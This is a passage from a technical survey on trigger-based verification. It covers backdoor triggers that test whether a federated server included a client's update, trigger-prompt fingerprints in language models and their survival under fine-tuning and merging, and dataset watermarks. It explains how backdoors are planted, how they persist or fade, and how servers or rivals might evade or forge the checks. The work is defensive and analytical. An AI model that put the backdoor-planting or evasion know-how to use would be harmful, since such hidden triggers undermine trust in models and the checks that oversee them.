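The tester will test the next model, so it computes the trigger gradient at w̃, an estimate of that model's weights. Ordinary training moves the weights during the round, and a gradient computed at the old weights might not fit the new ones. The estimate can only be rough because the tester can't see the other clients' updates. The simplest choice is w − ηg, the current model w after one ordinary step at learning rate η.

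Averaging over n clients shrinks the trigger gradient to α/n of the size the tester computed. Qin and colleagues set α to 10, which exactly offsets averaging over ten clients but would leave a tenth of the signal with 100. Their list of settings doesn't give the number of clients, but there must have been at least ten, because their simulated server omits a tenth of them. They also used a much higher learning rate for the trigger (0.5 or 2.0) than for ordinary data (0.01), so the strength of the signal didn't depend on α/n alone.

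The altered update has the same length and number format as an ordinary one, so the server handles it as usual. The masks or encryption hide which client is testing.

### Results and running time

Qin and colleagues trained for 100 rounds on three image collections: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each client's patch was 2 × 2 pixels, or four of an image's 1,024, and had a random position and colour. They tried both even and uneven splits of the data.

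The attack success rate was above 70% in every round when the server included the tester's update, and fell to about 10% when the server omitted it. After a final clean-up, ordinary accuracy was close to that of a federation without any tests.

The test is also fast. For comparison, Qin and colleagues timed the protocol from *LightVeriFL* (Buyukates, So and colleagues), which uses hashes that add up in the same way as the updates, and a cryptographic protocol that uses two servers. The table gives the time per round spent on verification alone.

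| Network and data | Trigger test | LightVeriFL | Two-server protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.39 s | 38.56 s | 274.32 s |
| MobileNetV1, SVHN | 0.67 s | 517.39 s | 1,800.76 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.03 s | 1,934.16 s | Not completed |

The two cryptographic protocols perform computationally intensive operations for every weight in the network, while the tester only trains briefly on its stamped images and runs them through the new model. On ResNet-18, embedding the trigger took 0.93 seconds and testing took 0.10 seconds.

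### The chance of catching an omission

A test reveals an omission only when the server leaves out the tester. If the server drops hospital 4 while hospital 7 is testing, hospital 7's trigger still works, so hospital 7 approves the round.

Suppose the server omits a share ρ of the clients in each of k rounds, and chance picks the tester afresh every time. The server escapes a single round with probability 1 − ρ, so

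P(caught at least once) = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

If the server omits a tenth of the clients, this formula gives a 99% chance of catching it after 44 rounds and 99.997% after 100. Qin and colleagues calculated their detection rate from the formula rather than measuring it over many runs. The formula also assumes that the test is always right. If an omitted tester still passed half the time, the chance of catching the server would be 5% per round and only 90% after 44 rounds.

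In the simulation, the server omitted a tenth of the clients in 50 randomly chosen rounds out of 100, so the tester was probably omitted about five times. The ASR dropped sharply in those rounds, which confirms that the test works, but five or so cases are too few to establish a rate of 99%.

The formula treats the testers as independent random draws, although the clients take turns. This makes a large difference when a server always omits the same client. The table shows the chance of catching such a server in a federation of ten clients if it doesn't know the order in which they test.

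| Rounds | Independent draws | Fixed rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 100% |
| 44 | 99% | 100% |

If the hospitals take turns, the omitted hospital's turn comes within ten rounds, and an accurate test will then reveal the omission. The formula therefore understates the protection against persistent omission. But neither arrangement protects much against a server that cheats rarely. A server that omits one hospital in one round has a 90% chance of going undetected.

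A rotation also gives the server periods when it can safely omit a hospital. After hospital 4 tests, it won't test again for nine rounds. If the server learns that hospital 4 was the tester, perhaps because the hospital complained openly, it can omit hospital 4 in all nine without risk. Drawing each tester at random would remove these safe periods, but a given hospital would then have a 35% chance of going ten rounds without a test.

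### Does the old signal disappear?

Each client reuses its trigger set, so a signal planted in round 3 has to fade before that hospital's next turn in round 13. Otherwise, the old signal could hide the omission of the hospital's contribution in round 13.

Ten rounds gives the signal little time to fade. If it lost 5% of its strength per round, 60% would be left at the hospital's next turn. To fall below a tenth of its original strength by then, it would have to lose about 21% per round. A federation of 100 clients would allow ten times as long for fading, but the signal would need a larger boost to survive the averaging.

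To show that the signals fade, Qin and colleagues updated a client's model with clean gradients only and tested it on the clients' trigger sets over many rounds. The attack success rate never exceeded 0.7, but this doesn't show that it returned to the null rate. A trigger that still scored 0.6 could also pass the threshold after a slightly favourable change in a later round, without any help from its owner.

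Their tests of the joint model are more reassuring. The ASR was above 0.7 for the current tester's triggers. For all other clients' triggers, including those of clients that had tested recently, they call it "negligible" but give no figure.

The scores in rounds with an omission were 10%, the chance rate for ten classes. They are stronger evidence of forgetting only if the omitted client's trigger had previously entered the model. In one experiment, the server omitted the tester every tenth round. If ten clients took turns, it would have omitted the same client each time. That client's trigger would never have entered the model, so its low score would not be evidence of forgetting. The simulation with 50 random rounds avoids this problem but provides only about five useful cases. On CIFAR-100, the chance rate with a random label is 1%, so a score of 10% would suggest that part of the backdoor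 remained or that the null rate was unusually high.

Qin and colleagues also finish by having the clients fine-tune the model on clean data. Some cleaning is necessary because the last few testers' signals have had little or no time to fade. But a federation that keeps updating a model while using it never reaches this step, so the model would always contain at least one working backdoor.

#### Evidence from attacks

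Research on attacks gives mixed support for rapid forgetting. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and let an attacker send one boosted update. The joint model learned to label cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. Backdoor accuracy reached almost 100% at once and then declined gradually.

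On CIFAR-10, however, the accuracy of these backdoors dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the other clients' training first moved the model away from the attacker's solution, but later rounds often led back to a solution that included the backdoor. Such a recovery would complicate an inclusion test, because a hospital could see its trigger fade after round 3, conclude that it had been erased, and find it working again in round 13.

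They also planted a backdoor in a word-prediction model at different stages of training. It disappeared quickly when they planted it early, because the clients were still learning common patterns and their combined update was large. A backdoor planted near the end of training, when the clients' updates mostly cancelled out, lasted much longer. An inclusion signal would therefore probably fade most slowly if added late in training, after each hospital has had several turns.

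*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains the experiment closest to Qin and colleagues' one-time signal. After the model had converged, each attacker sent one boosted update that taught it part of a pixel pattern. The table gives the ASR of the complete pattern 120 clean rounds later, for an existing attack and for the paper's more durable version. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

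| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attack | 64.6% | 70.7% | 0.95% |
| More durable version | 99.5% | 79.5% | 57.8% |

These scores exclude pictures that already belonged to the target class. With the existing attack on CIFAR-10, a client could have passed the 0.7 threshold 120 rounds later even if the server had omitted its new update. On traffic signs, almost nothing remained of the backdoor from the same attack. The attackers used larger patterns than Qin and colleagues and boosted their updates a hundredfold, so the signal would probably fade faster for hospitals. Whether a boosted signal fades within one rotation still needs to be measured in the federation that uses it.

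Repetition could make a backdoor harder to erase. A client that reuses its trigger retrains the same backdoor on every turn, and in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), ordinary stamped triggers declined only gradually after attackers had taken part for 400 rounds. The fixed order of turns could also be a problem. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) reports that large networks trained on a repeating sequence of tasks can start to recover a forgotten task before they train on it again. That work wasn't about triggers, but a rotation of testers has the same repeating structure.

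#### Using a new trigger each time

The simplest solution is for each client to make a new trigger set every round, with a different patch and label. A lingering response to an old red square would not help the server pass a test that uses a blue square in another corner. The client could also run its new triggers through the current global model before embedding them, and choose another patch if the attack success rate (ASR) was already high.

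New triggers would also help against forgery, because the server might recover an old trigger from the joint model. After an honest round, that model contains a working copy of the backdoor, and many secure aggregation protocols let the server see the model. The server could search it for the patch, much as Luo and Chow's Sanitizer does. A 2 × 2 patch has only 961 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image, although its colour can vary widely. Qin and colleagues argue that the server can't forge a test because each client creates its trigger on its own machine, but that wouldn't prevent this kind of search.

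If the server found the patch in round 3, it could train the model on that patch itself in round 13. The hospital's test would then pass whether or not the server had included the hospital's update. With a new trigger each time, the patch from round 3 would be out of date.

### Ways the test can fail

#### Reduced weight

A server might count an update at half its proper weight instead of omitting it. Masks make this difficult, because they cancel only if the server gives every update the same weight. Additively homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers, but it also lets the server multiply one client's encrypted update by a constant and so change its weight.

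If the server multiplies the tester's update by λ, the trigger signal enters the joint model at λα/n instead of α/n. The ASR may hardly change, just as it hardly changes when fine-tuning first damages the backdoor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues boosted an update by less than was needed to fully replace the joint model, backdoor accuracy was still high. A hospital could therefore pass its test even if the server had halved its influence.

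A smaller boosting factor would make the test more sensitive to reduced weight, but it would also cause more failures under an honest server. Qin and colleagues simulated only complete omissions, so their results don't show at what weight the ASR would fall below 0.7.

#### Dishonest testers

A hospital that falsely reports a failure can block one round in ten and damage the server's reputation. The other hospitals could ask that hospital to reveal its stamped images and run the test themselves, but a low ASR would be inconclusive, because the trigger would also be missing if the hospital had never sent it.

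To support its accusation, the hospital would have to show what it sent. If it had signed its masked update, it could later reveal the masks and let a judge check that the update contained the trigger gradient. But this would expose the update that secure aggregation was meant to protect, so a hospital might reasonably refuse even if its accusation were true.

False reports of success do less direct harm, because a tester can only conceal the omission of its own update. But a hospital that colludes with the server can reveal when it will be the tester. In a federation of ten, the server can then omit any of the other nine hospitals' updates in that round without being caught, because none of them is testing. One colluding hospital gives the server this opportunity in one round out of every ten, and drawing testers at random would give it about as often.

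#### Dropouts

If the tester disconnects before sending its update, the round has no test. A dropout is more disruptive in some other designs. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), for example, describes a protocol in which every client auditor must sign before aggregation, so one missing auditor halts the round.

The harder case is a tester that believes it sent an update but finds that its trigger doesn't work. The server may say the update never arrived. Cryptographic schemes have the same difficulty. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines its integrity guarantee for rounds in which everyone takes part, and says that a protocol that tolerates dropouts has to relax this guarantee, because a malicious omission looks just like a real dropout.

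If the server signed a receipt for each update before combining the updates, a hospital with a receipt and a failed test would have a much stronger complaint. The server could refuse to issue receipts, but it would be hard to blame the network if only one hospital repeatedly went without them.

#### Limits on the size of updates

A limit on the size of updates could also catch the tester's boosted update, even under secure aggregation. *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ACORN, in which each client proves in zero knowledge that its hidden update is within the permitted length. A boosted update might fail this check, and the server could then reject it without breaking the rules.

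The tester could shrink its update to fit the limit, but this would weaken the trigger signal. In a simulation by Bagdasaryan and colleagues with a length limit of 15, five of ten word-prediction backdoors needed updates longer than that. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, a tighter limit lowered the ASR over time but hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The hospitals could therefore adopt a limit, see training continue normally, and then see an honest server start to fail their inclusion tests.

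Giving the tester a higher limit wouldn't work well either. The server must not know who is testing, so any client could claim the exemption, including one that wanted to plant a harmful backdoor.

### Comparison with cryptographic checks

Rizzini and colleagues distinguish three things that a server may need to prove: that it used the right set of updates, combined them correctly, and gave everyone the same result. A trigger test provides evidence about the set of updates, but only for one client in each round. It provides little evidence that the server combined the updates correctly, because the server could add a small change without disturbing the trigger. Clients can check whether they all received the same model by comparing hashes of it.

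A cryptographic check of the arithmetic no longer has to take half an hour. Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, gives each update a short tag,

tag(w) = Σⱼ kⱼwⱼ mod R

where the wⱼ are the values in the update, the kⱼ are secret random numbers and R is a large prime. The tags of ten updates add up to the tag of their sum. The clients compute the tag of the total they receive and compare it with the sum of the individual tags. A server that changes the total without knowing the kⱼ has less than a 1 in R chance of passing, and R is slightly more than 2⁶⁰.

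For 80,000 weights, a client took 32 milliseconds to make a tag and 38 milliseconds to check the total. Both times grow in proportion to the number of weights. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, 140 times as many, so each client would need roughly ten seconds per round for both steps. By this estimate, the trigger test would be about ten times as fast as a cryptographic check on ResNet-18, not 1,900 times. The comparison is rough because Zhou ran each client on a single processor thread, while Qin and colleagues used a graphics card.

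Other designs also avoid much of the computation. *Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* (2024) reports that the VeriFL protocol can spread its checks over several rounds to reduce hashing. Zhu and colleagues report that FOVA is up to a thousand times as fast as the most similar earlier protocols. In *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each client hides check values inside its update before encrypting it, so the server adds them up along with the weights. These values resemble a trigger carried inside an update, but the model doesn't have to learn them or forget them afterwards.

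These protocols rely on assumptions that the trigger test doesn't need. Zhou's protocol needs two servers that don't collude, and Gao and colleagues use three. Zhou also assumes that clients follow the protocol, and acknowledges that verification fails if a client helps a server forge the total.

The tag can be correct even when a client's update has been left out. In Zhou's protocol, one server tells the other which clients sent updates. If the first server leaves hospital 4 off the list, both servers add up nine updates and nine tags, and the check passes. The hospitals learn how many updates went into the total, so they can see that one is missing, but the omission looks like an ordinary dropout. Rizzini and colleagues describe a similar gap in hash-based schemes, which can't tie the total to a declared set of participants.

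The server can close this gap by publishing the list of participants. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), clients check the list for each round, and different versions of it indicate an attack. In zkFL, which Rizzini and colleagues also survey, the server goes further and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it combined a particular set of encrypted updates. Each client can check that its own update is in that set.

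| | Trigger test | Zhou's tags | zkFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission disguised as a dropout | Only the tester can detect it | The count falls, but the check passes | The omitted client can detect it |
| Small change to the total | Probably missed | Detected | Detected |
| Coverage in each round | One client's update | The whole total | The whole total and every client's inclusion |
| Who can check | The tester | Every client | Anyone, through a public blockchain |
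| Main requirement | Old signals must fade | Two servers that don't collude | The server must generate a proof each round |

For ten hospitals that can hire two independent servers, linear tags and a signed list of participants would give a much stronger guarantee than triggers and would add perhaps ten seconds to each round. The trigger test makes more sense when there is only one server, the model is too large for cryptographic checks, and the main worry is that the server will keep leaving out the same hospital.

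## Trigger proofs in language models under fine-tuning and merging

A language model outputs text instead of a class, so an owner marks it by training it to give assigned replies to secret prompts. This mark is usually called a fingerprint, and the fingerprint success rate (FSR) is the share of secret prompts that get their assigned reply. The test otherwise works as it does for image classifiers.

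Chance matches are much rarer than in a ten-class task because a language model can write many different replies. In the *CTCC* (2025) tests, unmarked models never gave the fingerprint reply. A few prompts can therefore be good evidence. If an unmarked model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the assigned reply to each of ten prompts, it would match at least one in about 1% of tests and two or more in about 1 in 22,000.

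### Rare characters and hashed questions

Instructional Fingerprinting (Jiashu Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that ordinary users would never type, such as a meaningless mixture of Chinese, Japanese and Cyrillic characters. All the prompts have the same reply, such as "hedgehog". *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of prompt. One begins "кихゼ命市ズ之" and should produce "Time Changes Everything".

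Chain&Hash, which Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem also introduced in 2024, uses natural questions and selects each reply with a cryptographic hash. The owner might hash the question "Which month tastes most like copper?" and use the result to select "lantern" from a list of words. This makes it harder for a rival to forge a fingerprint from a stolen model's answers, because the hash would have selected different ones. The rival could still try thousands of questions until a few matched by luck. Hashing all the questions together prevents this, because changing one question then changes every reply.

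Natural questions also attract less attention as triggers. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *EverTracer* (2025) measured it with a LLaMA-3 chat model and found averages of 48 and 166 for two sets of ordinary prompts. Chain&Hash questions fell within that range, at 86, while Instructional Fingerprinting prompts averaged 1,048. But fingerprints that use natural questions are more likely to be triggered by accident. *CTCC* reports false activation rates of up to 10% for Chain&Hash and 2.4% for Instructional Fingerprinting.

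### Fingerprints after fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), both to insert the fingerprint and to fine-tune the model afterwards. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, trains two much smaller matrices A and B, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank, which sets the size of A and B, and α is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 8, then A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training therefore takes fewer computing resources, but the change to W can still be large enough to disturb a fingerprint.

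The 2026 results conflict on Instructional Fingerprinting. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning made it unreliable and erased Chain&Hash entirely. In *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Instructional Fingerprinting survived perfectly, while a method called HashChain fell to zero. *DNF* cites Russinovich and Salem's paper for HashChain, so it is the same method as Chain&Hash. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Instructional Fingerprinting again on three models.

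The table compares these results. Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and UltraChat are collections of instructions or conversations, and ChatDoctor contains medical conversations. When a row lists several FSRs, they are in the same order as the datasets.

| Experiment | Model | Fine-tuning data | Length | Method | FSR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KinGuard* | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B | Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly | 2 epochs | Chain&Hash | 0%, 0%, 0% |
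| *KinGuard* | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B | Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly | 2 epochs | Instructional Fingerprinting | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| *KinGuard* | Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly | 2 epochs | Chain&Hash | 0%, 10%, 0% |
| *KinGuard* | Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly | 2 epochs | Instructional Fingerprinting | 12.5%, 87.5%, 37.5% |
| *DNF* | Mistral-7B | Dolly, UltraChat (5,000 examples each) | Not given | Chain&Hash | 0%, 0% |
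| *DNF* | Mistral-7B | Dolly, UltraChat (5,000 examples each) | Not given | Instructional Fingerprinting | 100%, 100% |
| Hong and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly | Not given | Instructional Fingerprinting | 80%, 80%, 70% |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Llama3.2-3B | Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly | Not given | Instructional Fingerprinting | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 15 models, 0.5B to 7B | Alpaca or ChatDoctor | 3 epochs | Prompt2Fingerprint | 146 of 150 marked copies passed |

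The percentages are coarse because the prompt sets are small. In the comparison in *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Instructional Fingerprinting has 8 prompts and Chain&Hash has 10. If *KinGuard* used the same numbers, the 12.5% it reports is one prompt out of eight, and the 10% for a method it describes as erased is one out of ten.

### Why the results differ

*KinGuard* and *DNF* agree about Chain&Hash, but they disagree about Instructional Fingerprinting, largely because they tested different models. *KinGuard* used LLaMA and Qwen models, while *DNF* compared the methods on Mistral. *EverTracer* gave four marked models the same LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, ShareGPT and Dolly. The FSR of Instructional Fingerprinting fell to 0% on both LLaMA models, but was 100%, 75% and 100% on Mistral and 50%, 25% and 50% on Falcon, respectively.

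The LLaMA results are not fully independent. *KinGuard*, *EverTracer* and *CTCC* share a lead author, Zhenhua Xu, and give identical figures for the older methods on LLaMA2, probably from the same runs. *EverTracer* and *CTCC* acknowledge that their results for Instructional Fingerprinting differ from those its inventors reported.

The base model can't be the whole explanation, because Hong and colleagues measured 70% to 80% on Llama3-8B, where *KinGuard* reports 0%. Oddly, on their other two models, storing the weights at 8-bit precision reduced the FSR from 100% to 0%, although this changes the weights very little. Yet on Llama3.2-3B the same fingerprint scored 100% in a merged model where the marked model's nominal share was only 20%. In *CTCC*, Instructional Fingerprinting kept a perfect score on LLaMA2 and Mistral even at 4 bits. Differences in how each group inserted or tested the fingerprint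 probably matter as much as the fine-tuning.

A low learning rate may help explain why Prompt2Fingerprint did so well. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.00002, a fifth of the rate that Hong and colleagues used. *KinGuard* and *DNF* don't give their fine-tuning rates, so we can't compare all four.

Chen and colleagues also use a test that is much easier to pass. They sample 100 replies to the secret prompt and 100 to a neutral one, and score how closely each reply resembles the target. A copy passes if the two sets of scores differ significantly at the 5% level. Four exact replies out of 100 would be enough if the others had nothing in common with the target. An unmarked model might pass too, since different prompts lead to different replies, and with 200 samples even a small difference can be significant. The near-complete survival therefore can't be compared directly with an FSR based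 on exact replies.

Unlike the other methods, Chen and colleagues' is meant for developers who want to give each customer a copy with its own fingerprint, so that a leaked copy identifies the customer. They train a separate network that takes a description of a fingerprint as input and produces the LoRA matrices in one step. Training this network takes 25 to 120 hours, but each new fingerprint needs no further training.

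Instructional Fingerprinting often outlasts Chain&Hash, plausibly because of the prompts and replies each uses. Chain&Hash uses ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary questions directly changes how a model answers them, whereas the strings of rare characters in Instructional Fingerprinting's prompts hardly occur in the new data. Chain&Hash also needs a different reply for each question. Ngo and colleagues similarly found that triggers in image classifiers usually lasted longer when they shared one label than when they had several. But Instructional Fingerprinting also wraps its prompts in a dialogue template and trains on about 14 times as much ordinary dialogue as fingerprint data. Either could contribute to the difference, and no experiment here varies these features one at a time.

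### Merging

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training, often to join their skills. In the simplest case, the merged model is a weighted average of the marked model θ_M and another model θ_D:

θ = a θ_M + (1 − a) θ_D

Suppose inserting the fingerprint changed a model's weights by s. If that model is merged, with coefficient a, with a model that lacks the change, the merged model contains a·s. Federated averaging dilutes changes in the same way, but merging happens only once and usually involves only two models.

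Task arithmetic, a common merging method, multiplies each model's changes from a shared base model by that model's share, then adds them all to the base. When the shares add up to 1, this gives the same result as a weighted average of the models. TIES discards each model's smallest changes, chooses a direction (up or down) for every weight, and averages only the remaining changes in that direction. A change made by only one model can therefore enter the merged model almost undiluted, however small that model's assigned share is.

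The table shows the FSR when *ForgetMark* merged a marked Mistral-7B with the chat version of the same model.

| Share of marked model | Instructional, average | Instructional, TIES | Chain&Hash, average | Chain&Hash, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
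| 30% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |

*DNF* used the same pair of models and also found Instructional Fingerprinting much more durable than Chain&Hash, which had largely vanished at a share of 50% under averaging and 60% under TIES.

On LLaMA2-7B, *KinGuard* reports that merging with WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, rapidly erased both fingerprints. *CTCC* reports on the same pair in more detail. Chain&Hash stopped working even when the marked model had an 80% share. Instructional Fingerprinting held up better under averaging but failed under TIES, the reverse of what happened on Mistral. One possible reason is that WizardMath's changes are larger. TIES gives more weight to large changes when it chooses a direction, so WizardMath's changes could override the fingerprint's. Whatever the cause, results for one pair of models don't reliably predict results for another.

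### Newer designs built to last

Newer fingerprints are designed to combine natural prompts with durability. *CTCC* spreads the trigger over two turns of a conversation. If a user says they dislike drinking water and then mentions drinking three bottles that day, the model responds to the contradiction with the fixed reply. The owner can keep inventing new contradictions, so revealing a few still leaves others to use as proof. After fine-tuning, its FSR was at least 77.9% in eight of nine tests and 41.1% in the other.

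The trigger in *DNF* requires both a style and a detail within it, such as Shakespearean prose containing a particular choice of words. On Mistral, the fingerprint scored 76% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 89% after fine-tuning on UltraChat. The older Instructional Fingerprinting survived fine-tuning better. When models were averaged, the *DNF* fingerprint scored 97% if the fingerprinted model had a 50% share, 66% at 40% and 0% at 30%.

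Two designs replace the fixed reply with memorised text. *EverTracer* trains the model on 100 news texts and checks whether the model assigns them higher probability than slightly reworded versions. The check needs access to the model's token probabilities. The threshold allows 5% of texts the model has never seen to pass. Even the lowest score, 15% on Mistral after training on Alpaca, is evidence of the mark, because an unmarked model would score that high only about once in 7,000 tests if the texts are independent.

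*KinGuard* trains the model on more than 300 stories about two invented families. This resembles a mark hidden in a text corpus, except that the owner does the training. The owner then supplies the first half of each story and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the second half. The "FSR" is the chance that a private story scores higher than a control text, so 50% means that the test doesn't distinguish them. An unmarked LLaMA2 scored 55%, and the marked one scored 62% after fine-tuning on Dolly. The paper's results table lists that 62% beside a competitor's 0%, which makes the fingerprint look much stronger than it is.

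In *ForgetMark*, the owner selects 100 questions that the model answers confidently and trains it to avoid those answers, while also training it on ordinary tasks. After merging, the fingerprint had an FSR of 100% under both methods when the marked model's share was 50%. Under TIES, the FSR was still 100% at a 10% share.

*ForgetMark* uses a missing answer as evidence, but a model might lack an answer for many other reasons. The paper sets its thresholds using models without the fingerprint and reports almost no false positives. A judge should also merge an unmarked Mistral with the same second model to check that merging alone doesn't remove the answers.

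Fine-tuning weakens this fingerprint by gradually bringing the suppressed answers back, whereas it weakens most others by making the model forget something the owner taught it. In the test that needs only the model's text output, the FSR fell from 100% to 82% after 1,000 steps, 55% after 5,000 and 18% after 20,000.

#### Semantic fingerprints with error correction

The strongest reported results come from SimPrint, Hong and colleagues' own design. It hides an owner's eight-letter name in the answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two possible answers. Each answer stands for one bit, and the whole set forms 24 bytes, of which 16 are there for error correction. If e bytes are wrong and r are missing, the owner can recover the name as long as

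2e + r ≤ 16

This allows for eight wrong bytes if none are missing. The owner edits one layer of the model to change its answers. About half the questions need no change, because the owner can decide in secret which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. A cheat could otherwise choose an assignment that makes any model's answers spell any name, so the owner has to register a commitment to the assignment before release.

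SimPrint scored 100% on three models in all the main tests of fine-tuning, merging, pruning and reduced precision. It also worked when a service added its own instructions to the prompt, including one to talk like a pirate. An unrelated model whose answers amounted to random bytes would pass about twice in 10³³ tests.

The main tests at a 20% share used only TIES and a variant of it. With plain averaging at that share, Llama3-8B gave about 20 wrong answers out of 192. If these errors were scattered at random, they would damage around 14 of the 24 bytes, far more than the code can repair. In a separate test, the name could not be recovered even with 90.6% of the answers correct.

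SimPrint also does some harm. Most of the roughly 96 answers it changes probably become false, because its questions follow the format of a collection that pairs true facts with false alternatives. The three models also lost two to four percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and did worse on four of the other eight benchmarks. Hong and colleagues attribute these small losses to noise, but the losses appear in all three models.

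#### Who tests the fingerprints

The teams that design these methods usually also run the comparisons, and they put more effort into making their own method work than into making older ones work. Five of the papers discussed here have the same lead author, and each reports weaker results for Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain&Hash than for its own new design. Chen and colleagues test no competing methods.

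Hong and colleagues' tests of competing methods come closest to an independent comparison, though they were also promoting their own design. They confirmed that CTCC lasts on Llama3-8B, where it scored 94.7% to 100% after fine-tuning. On Llama3.2-3B it scored between 26.3% and 70.5%. On Qwen3-8B it started at only 62.1% and fell to zero, which suggests that they never embedded it properly. A neutral group could give a more conclusive comparison by first checking that each fingerprint works as well as its inventors report, and by using the same models, number of prompts and fine-tuning for every method.

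The tests also cover only fairly small models. Most have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest, a Qwen2.5 model in *CTCC*, has 14 billion. A larger model has more room to store a fingerprint without disturbing other knowledge, but that doesn't show how long the fingerprint would last under the long and varied training that companies give their models.

People can also set out to suppress a fingerprint deliberately, and both *EverTracer* and *CTCC* leave tests against dedicated removal methods to later work.

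### Comparing models without a trigger

An owner can avoid these problems by comparing the internals of two models. This needs no trigger, so it also works for models released without a fingerprint. *SELF* (2025) compares the singular values and eigenvalues of the weights, numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches its inputs. It recognised all six fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B in its test, including some that an older weight-based method missed.

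Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare two models' internal activity instead. They run the same ten passages through both models and sort each model's neurons into 64 groups, each made up of neurons that tend to be active together. They then correlate the activity of each group in one model with that of each group in the other over the course of the text, and report the highest correlation. It was 0.95 between LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, and 0.96 for the corresponding pair of Qwen2.5 models. The score fell for versions of LLaMA2 with much more training, up to 700 billion additional tokens, but Liu, Ning and colleagues still consider it a valid sign of common origin.

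A judge would need to know how high unrelated models score, measured over many pairs, because taking the best of 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations raises the score even for models with nothing in common. Similarity also doesn't show which model came first or who helped train it. The method requires access to the suspect model's weights or internal activity, which a company that only sells answers to queries can withhold.

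## Showing that a dataset was used in someone else's training

A developer can fingerprint a language model while training it. A hospital that publishes photographs for research use only, and later suspects a company of training a commercial classifier on them, has much less control. It didn't choose the company's network or training settings, its photographs may be a small part of the company's data, and it can usually only query the finished model. The hospital therefore has to add any mark to the photographs before publishing them.

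Without a mark in the data, the evidence is often poor. Membership inference looks for signs that a model was trained on particular data, such as unusually confident predictions. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports tests of such methods on five kinds of text from pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. The average score for each kind was 0.50 or 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Combining several methods raised it to at most 0.57.

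### Testing against keys that nobody used

To prepare a mark and test for it later, the owner does the following:

1. Draw a secret key at random, such as a string of characters or a stamp with a label, and register a commitment to it.
2. Use the key to mark a small share of the data, then publish the data.
3. Query the suspect model and score how strongly it responds to the key.
4. Score the same model on many other keys, drawn in the same way but never put into any data.

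In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add the same random string to the end of many documents. The score is the model's loss on that string, which is low if the model predicts it well. Suppose the owner draws 999 more random strings and the real one has the lowest loss of all 1,000. If the model had never trained on the marked documents, the real string would be no more likely than any other to come first, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 1,000. If it came 20th, the chance of ranking at least that high would be 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

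If the real key ranks r-th among M keys, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong without the marked data) is r/M. This requires no assumptions about how the model works, because a model that predicts every odd string well will also predict the unused ones well. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) adopted the ranking test in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* because the standard formulas could go wrong, with some combinations of model, documents and key giving high scores without any training on the mark.

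With 999 unused keys, the p-value can't go below 1 in 1,000, so an owner who searches many models needs more unused keys. Many papers instead report a z-score relative to the unused keys' scores. Turning a large z-score into a tiny probability requires assuming that those scores are normally distributed.

As with a trigger set, the commitment stops a dishonest owner from choosing the key after seeing the model. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), a study of counterfeit dataset marks, defines the usual test as taking a model, a trigger pattern and a target label and returning yes or no. None of those inputs shows that the published data contained the trigger, so a judge should also check the released data for it. Even a valid match doesn't show where the company got the data, which may have come from somebody else's copy.

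### Marks in image collections

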